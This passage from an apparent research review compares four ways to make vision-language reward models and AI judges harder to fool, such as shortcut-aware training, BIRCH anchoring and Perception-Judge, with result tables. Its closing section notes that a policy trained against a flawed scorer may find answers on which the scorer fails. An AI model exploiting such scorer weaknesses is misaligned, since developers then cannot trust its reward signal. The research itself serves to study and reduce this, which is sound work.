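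Wording alone settles most pairs in the datasets that Li and colleagues studied, so a reward model can learn them without using the images. Their remedy, shortcut-aware training, keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. They train two reward models side by side from the same starting weights. The full model receives the images, and its text-only twin does not. For each pair, they calculate the weight

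$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}$$

from the losses of the two models, and multiply the full model's loss by w.

Suppose the twin has a loss of 0.1 on one pair and the full model has a loss of 0.3. The twin gives the preferred answer a 90 percent probability without the picture, and the pair's weight is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. On another pair, the twin has a loss of 1.5 (a probability of 22 percent) and the full model has a loss of 0.5 (61 percent), so the weight is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. The second pair counts three times as much as the first because the wording alone isn't enough to identify the preferred answer.

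The weight depends on how the two losses compare, not on how easy the pair is. If both models have a loss of 0.1, the weight is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 if both have a loss of 1.5. A pair therefore drops below 0.5 only while the full model is doing worse on it than the twin. In an idealised analysis, Li and colleagues derive

$$w \approx \frac{1}{2-\rho}$$

where ρ is the share of the uncertainty left by the text that the image removes. By this formula, the weight runs from 0.5 when the image adds nothing to 1 when it settles the matter. In real training the range can be wider, as the first example shows, because the twin may learn a shortcut faster than the full model.

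For InternVL2-8B, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent, while accuracy on familiar ones fell slightly, from 91.4 to 90.2 percent, so the gap between the two shrank by about half. Shortcut-failure degradation, which measures how far the full model fails where a text-only model fails, fell in all six combinations of training and test data. The gain on unfamiliar data was 6.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter version and 6.4 for the 2-billion one.

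A small loss on familiar data is expected if the reward model has stopped using shortcuts that work there. But the weight can't separate shortcuts from faults that deserve a lower score in any dataset, such as an answer contradicting itself, so pairs that teach the model to notice those faults may also lose weight.

Most of the extra compute goes into training a second model of the same size. Developers discard this second model afterwards, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than before.

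### Selection with the retrained reward models

Li and colleagues then repeated their best-of-64 test with the new reward models. The table shows GPT-4o's grades with shortcut-aware training and, in brackets, the change from the ordinary reward model trained on the same data.

| Reward model trained on | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 50.2 (+1.2) | 84.7 (+4.2) | 3.74 (+0.04) |
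| POVID | 47.3 (+0.6) | 73.8 (+4.2) | 3.71 (+0.28) |
| RLHF-V | 44.5 (+4.6) | 79.6 (+6.5) | 3.61 (+0.06) |

Unlike with the ordinary reward models, all nine results are better than no selection, though POVID's LLaVA-Bench score is only half a point better.

The improvement is clearer for general quality than for hallucination. On MMHal-V, the hallucination test, selection with the ordinary VLFeedback reward model had already raised the grade by 0.44, and the new training added only 0.04. For RLHF-V, the gains were 0.29 and 0.06. Only the POVID model improved much on this test with the new training. Since GPT-4o tends to favour informative answers, some of the gain on LLaVA-Bench could come from fuller answers rather than more accurate ones.

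### Correcting both answers before comparing them

A prompted judge has no training pairs to reweight, so Zou and colleagues changed the judging procedure instead. Their method, BIRCH, has three steps:

1. The judge revises each candidate answer against the image. It corrects errors, removes claims that the image does not support and notes what it removed.
2. The judge merges the two revised answers into a single text, called the anchor.
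3. The judge compares the original answers with the anchor and chooses the better one.

In one example, an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747. The judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the picture does not confirm the exact model. The anchor is meant to cover every detail in either answer, corrected where necessary, so that the judge can look up each claim when it compares the two answers.

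The table shows results on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark before and after BIRCH. A pair again counts as misleading if people preferred the less informative answer.

| Judge | All pairs | Aligned pairs | Misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 → 75.8 | 85.3 → 90.1 | 26.3 → 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 → 75.1 | 82.2 → 86.6 | 29.3 → 50.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 → 73.4 | 79.9 → 83.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 |
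| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 → 71.2 | 80.4 → 82.9 | 33.3 → 46.2 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 → 63.1 | 68.6 → 71.9 | 39.1 → 44.4 |

Every judge improved on both kinds of pairs, and four of the five now beat the 68 percent that a judge would get by always choosing the more informative answer. If half the pairs were misleading, GPT-4o would score 67.7 percent instead of 55.8.

GPT-4o still gets more than half of the misleading pairs wrong, and the best judge in the table scores only two points above chance on them. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.8 points, about the same level as after equalising the answers' lengths, though that figure came from a different selection of pairs.

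Gains were smaller on VL-RewardBench, where GPT-4o rose from 61.1 to 67.0 percent. Judges with weaker vision also gained less. LLaVA-1.6-34B, for example, rose from 59.0 to 61.5 percent on MLLM-as-a-Judge. A judge that misreads the picture will write a poor anchor, and Zou and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5 score the answers and anchors. The original answers averaged 3.10 and 3.21, anchors by LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74, and anchors by Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 4.38. The anchors combine details from two answers, so a bias toward detail in GPT-5 could have raised their scores.

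Another reason for some caution is that Zou and colleagues corrected the benchmark labels, which could favour a method that steers the judge towards visual accuracy. Both columns of results use the corrected labels, but the gain might be smaller on the original ones.

### The judge's own answer as a reference

BIRCH requires a second pass through the model, which might improve accuracy regardless of what the judge writes in it. Zou and colleagues tested this with two simpler methods. The judge either captioned the image first or used its own answer to the question as the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy was 65.8 percent with the caption and 65.1 percent with its own answer, slightly below the 66.5 percent it had reached with neither, so the extra pass alone does not explain BIRCH's gain.

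GPT-4o's own answer helped on misleading pairs but lowered accuracy on aligned pairs from 85.3 to 80.7 percent. Because most pairs are aligned, overall accuracy fell.

In one example, the question was what some red street signs meant. Both candidate answers correctly said that vehicles may not enter the street. The answer people preferred added that the signs stood at the beginning of the street, where approaching drivers could see them. GPT-4o had not mentioned the signs' position in its own answer, so as judge it called this true detail speculative and chose the other answer. With BIRCH, the anchor included the position, and GPT-4o chose the fuller answer.

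The judge's own answer can also be wrong. When Llama-3.2-Vision-90B was asked which country a map highlighted, it named only New Zealand, although Australia was highlighted too. It then rejected the answer that mentioned both. When it used BIRCH, it wrote the anchor with that answer in its input, and the anchor named both countries.

A caption causes the opposite problem. In the park bench example, the caption did not say whether a name was visible, so nothing in it contradicted the invented name, and the judge accepted the name.

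A judge that writes its reference before reading the candidates can't copy their mistakes, but it will leave out some details and then can't check them. BIRCH covers those details but risks copying a false one into the anchor. For the chart of TikTok likes, GPT-4o wrote the wrong figure of 5.2 million into the anchor, then chose the wrong answer because it matched the anchor.

The judge can also err when the anchor is reliable. In the balloon example, it chose the answer that left out what was inside. The judging prompt may contribute to such errors because it still lists depth, creativity and level of detail among the criteria, and it describes the anchor as reliable and accurate even when it isn't.

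The second pass roughly doubles the judging time. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B took 7.47 seconds per pair on one A100 graphics processor, up from 3.87. The added time grows when many models answer the same question, because BIRCH needs a new anchor for each pair, whereas a judge could reuse its own answer for every comparison. Comparing ten models on one question would take 45 anchors.

### Training a judge on deliberate visual errors

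Park and colleagues retrained the judge itself. Their method, Perception-Judge, trains it on about 3,000 sets of the three kinds of answer described earlier. The judge learns to rank the correct answer first, the one with only a visual error second, and the one with both a visual error and bad reasoning last.

To build the set, Park and colleagues took preferred answers from MMPR, a public preference dataset, and kept only those that matched the answer key. A strong vision-language model then listed visual details relevant to the question and rewrote each answer with some of those details changed. The researchers discarded any rewrite that still reached the right conclusion.

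During training, the judge sees the image, the question and all three answers, reasons in writing and scores each answer. Its reward is

$$R = F\left(1-\frac{d}{3}\right)$$

where F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 if not, and d measures how far the judge's ranking is from the correct one. The correct order earns 1, and a complete reversal earns 0. Swapping two neighbouring answers in the correct order earns 2/3, and the two remaining orders earn 1/3. These values equal the share of the three pairwise comparisons that the judge gets right.

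A judge could earn most of this reward without looking at the image. If it always recognised the bad reasoning from the text, put that answer last and guessed the order of the other two, it would earn 1 in half of cases and 2/3 in the rest. That averages 0.83, so only the remaining sixth of the reward depends on finding the visual error.

That sixth can still have a strong effect, because the judge writes five verdicts on each set of answers and the training method standardises the rewards across those five, as in the captioning experiments of Xing and colleagues.

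### Results on edited and natural answers

The clearest improvement was on pairs where the wrong answer had only a visual error. After Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge-VL-7B, its accuracy on these pairs rose from 76.6 to 85.7 percent. The share of pairs it ranked wrongly after misreading the image fell from 9.4 to 6.7 percent, and the share it ranked wrongly despite reading the image correctly fell further, from 14.1 to 7.6 percent. This suggests that the training mainly taught the judge to use what it already read correctly in the image when ranking answers.

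But the errors in this test resemble those in the training set, so the judge may have learned to recognise the wording of edited answers. Text-only reward models learned to do this almost perfectly on POVID. Training a text-only version of the judge on the same sets of three would show how much of the improvement depends on the image.

MLLM-as-a-Judge is a more independent check because the models that wrote its answers were not told to insert errors. The table gives the percentage of pairs, excluding ties, on which each judge agreed with people, and the mean correlation between the judge's scores and human scores over 14 tasks.

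| Judge | Pairwise agreement | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 62.3 | 0.30 |
| The same, after training | 64.5 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 66.3 | 0.36 |
| The same, after training | 69.1 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 0.44 |

Agreement rose by two or three points on ordinary answers, compared with nine on the pairs edited to include errors. Some of this difference is expected, since people may prefer an answer for many reasons unrelated to visual errors. Still, the difference means that a judge's improvement on inserted errors is a poor guide to its improvement on ordinary answers.

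The correlations in the table are simple means of the 14 results. By this measure, training helps the judges, but GPT-4o remains ahead of them. Park and colleagues report higher averages for their trained judges, 0.466 for Flex-Judge and 0.457 for the Qwen model, and conclude that these score single answers about as well as GPT-4o. Those two averages are not simple means, unlike the 0.439 reported for GPT-4o.

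Another experiment separates the effect of the special data from the effect of further training. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge on 10,000 examples in three ways:

| Training | Pairwise agreement | Distance from human rankings (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 0.517 |
| Ordinary MMPR pairs | 64.1 | 0.515 |
| Pairs with deliberate errors | 64.4 | 0.513 |
| Sets of three with the ranking reward | 64.8 | 0.500 |

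On this benchmark, pairwise agreement rose by 2.5 points, of which ordinary preference pairs contributed 1.8, the ranking reward 0.4, and the deliberate visual errors 0.3. Most of the improvement in choosing between two answers therefore did not depend on the visual errors. The ranking reward mattered more for ranking several answers at once, which is what it trains the judge to do.

The method also produced a modest gain at a larger scale, raising the pairwise agreement of a 32-billion-parameter version of Flex-Judge from 69.4 to 70.9 percent.

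Park and colleagues used eight high-end graphics processors for each training run and proprietary models to help create the data. They note that the method takes more computation than direct preference optimization. The trained judge needs no extra pass, but it still got 14.3 percent of the edited pairs wrong. In nearly half of those errors, it had misread the picture. Fixing that may require improving the model's vision rather than its judging.

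### Telling the judge to inspect each input

The easiest method is to change the judge's prompt. Lee and colleagues tried two versions on the benchmark where they removed or replaced the question or image. In the short version, they told the judge to verify the question, the image and the answer. In the structured version, they told it to break the task into criteria, inspect each input in turn, and combine its findings.

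They also tested a prompt that only explained what scores from 1 to 10 meant. This helps show how much results change when the prompt is reworded without telling the judge to check the image. The table gives the average result over all nine tests, with 1 being perfect.

| Judge | Original prompt | Score guide | Short version | Structured version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.609 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
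| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

The score guide changed results by no more than 0.016. GPT-5 mini gained about twice that from either version, and Qwen3-VL gained four times as much from the structured one. LLaVA-Critic did clearly worse with the short version and gained only 0.006 from the structured one, which is too small to mean much. Its fine-tuning for judging may have made it less responsive to unfamiliar instructions, but results from one model aren't enough to establish that.

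Even with its gains, GPT-5 mini remained far behind the best judges. Its average score rose by 0.033, or about 0.3 in total across nine tests. If all of that gain had come from the black-image test, its score on that test would have risen from 0.11 to 0.41, while Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.91 with the original prompt. Choosing a different judge can therefore matter much more than changing the instructions.

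These tests don't measure whether a judge catches one false detail in a fluent answer about the right picture. Khan and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would, since their judges missed many inserted errors even though the plain prompt mentioned agreement with the image.

The short version adds little computation because it only lengthens the prompt. The structured version also requires the judge to generate more text before it gives a score.

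### Which results can be compared

BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge by nine points, while Perception-Judge raised agreement on the same benchmark by two or three. These gains do not show that BIRCH is the better method, partly because the two methods started from different judges. Reports of GPT-4o's starting accuracy also differ. It was 66.5 percent in Zou and colleagues' tests, but Park and colleagues cite 73.6 percent. That seven-point difference is larger than most of the improvements, and corrected labels, different prompts and the treatment of ties could all contribute to it.

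Running Perception-Judge on the pairs that Zou and colleagues sorted by informativeness would give a fairer comparison. It would also show whether training on visual errors helps when the false answer is more informative, which is not clear from the overall agreement figures. A developer could combine the methods by using BIRCH with a retrained judge.

The results for shortcut-aware training and the inspection prompts can't be compared on the same scale. Researchers tested shortcut-aware training by measuring how reward models perform on unfamiliar datasets, and tested the prompts by measuring how judges react to altered inputs. All the scorers they used with these methods date from 2025 or earlier.

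### From a better scorer to a more accurate policy

None of these experiments trained a policy against the improved scorer, so they don't show that any of the four methods makes a trained model describe images more accurately.

The best-of-64 test comes closest. Li and colleagues also calculated results for fewer answers and found that their reward models held up better than ordinary ones as the number grew. This is encouraging, but selection only picks among answers the policy already writes. Training can move the policy towards answers it used to write very rarely, and the scorer may fail on those in new ways.

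The results on misleading pairs suggest how much a judge would need to improve for training to favour the better answer. Suppose a policy can write either a fuller but worse answer or a plainer but better one, and the judge behaves as it did on those pairs. GPT-4o would choose the fuller answer 74 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt and 55 percent of the time with BIRCH, so training with BIRCH would still favour the worse answer, but less strongly. With BIRCH and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B or Gemini-2.5-Flash as judge, the two answers would win about equally often, and training would push the policy only weakly towards the better one.

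BIRCH is also awkward to use in reinforcement learning, which usually needs a score for each answer rather than a winner for each pair. It would be easier to use in direct preference optimization, because a developer could use it to label the training pairs.

The closest evidence from a trained policy comes from LLaVA-RLHF, which both gave the reward model human-written captions and added penalties, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. A clearer test would be to train the same policy twice, once against an ordinary scorer and once against an improved one, and have people count the true and false claims in the answers.
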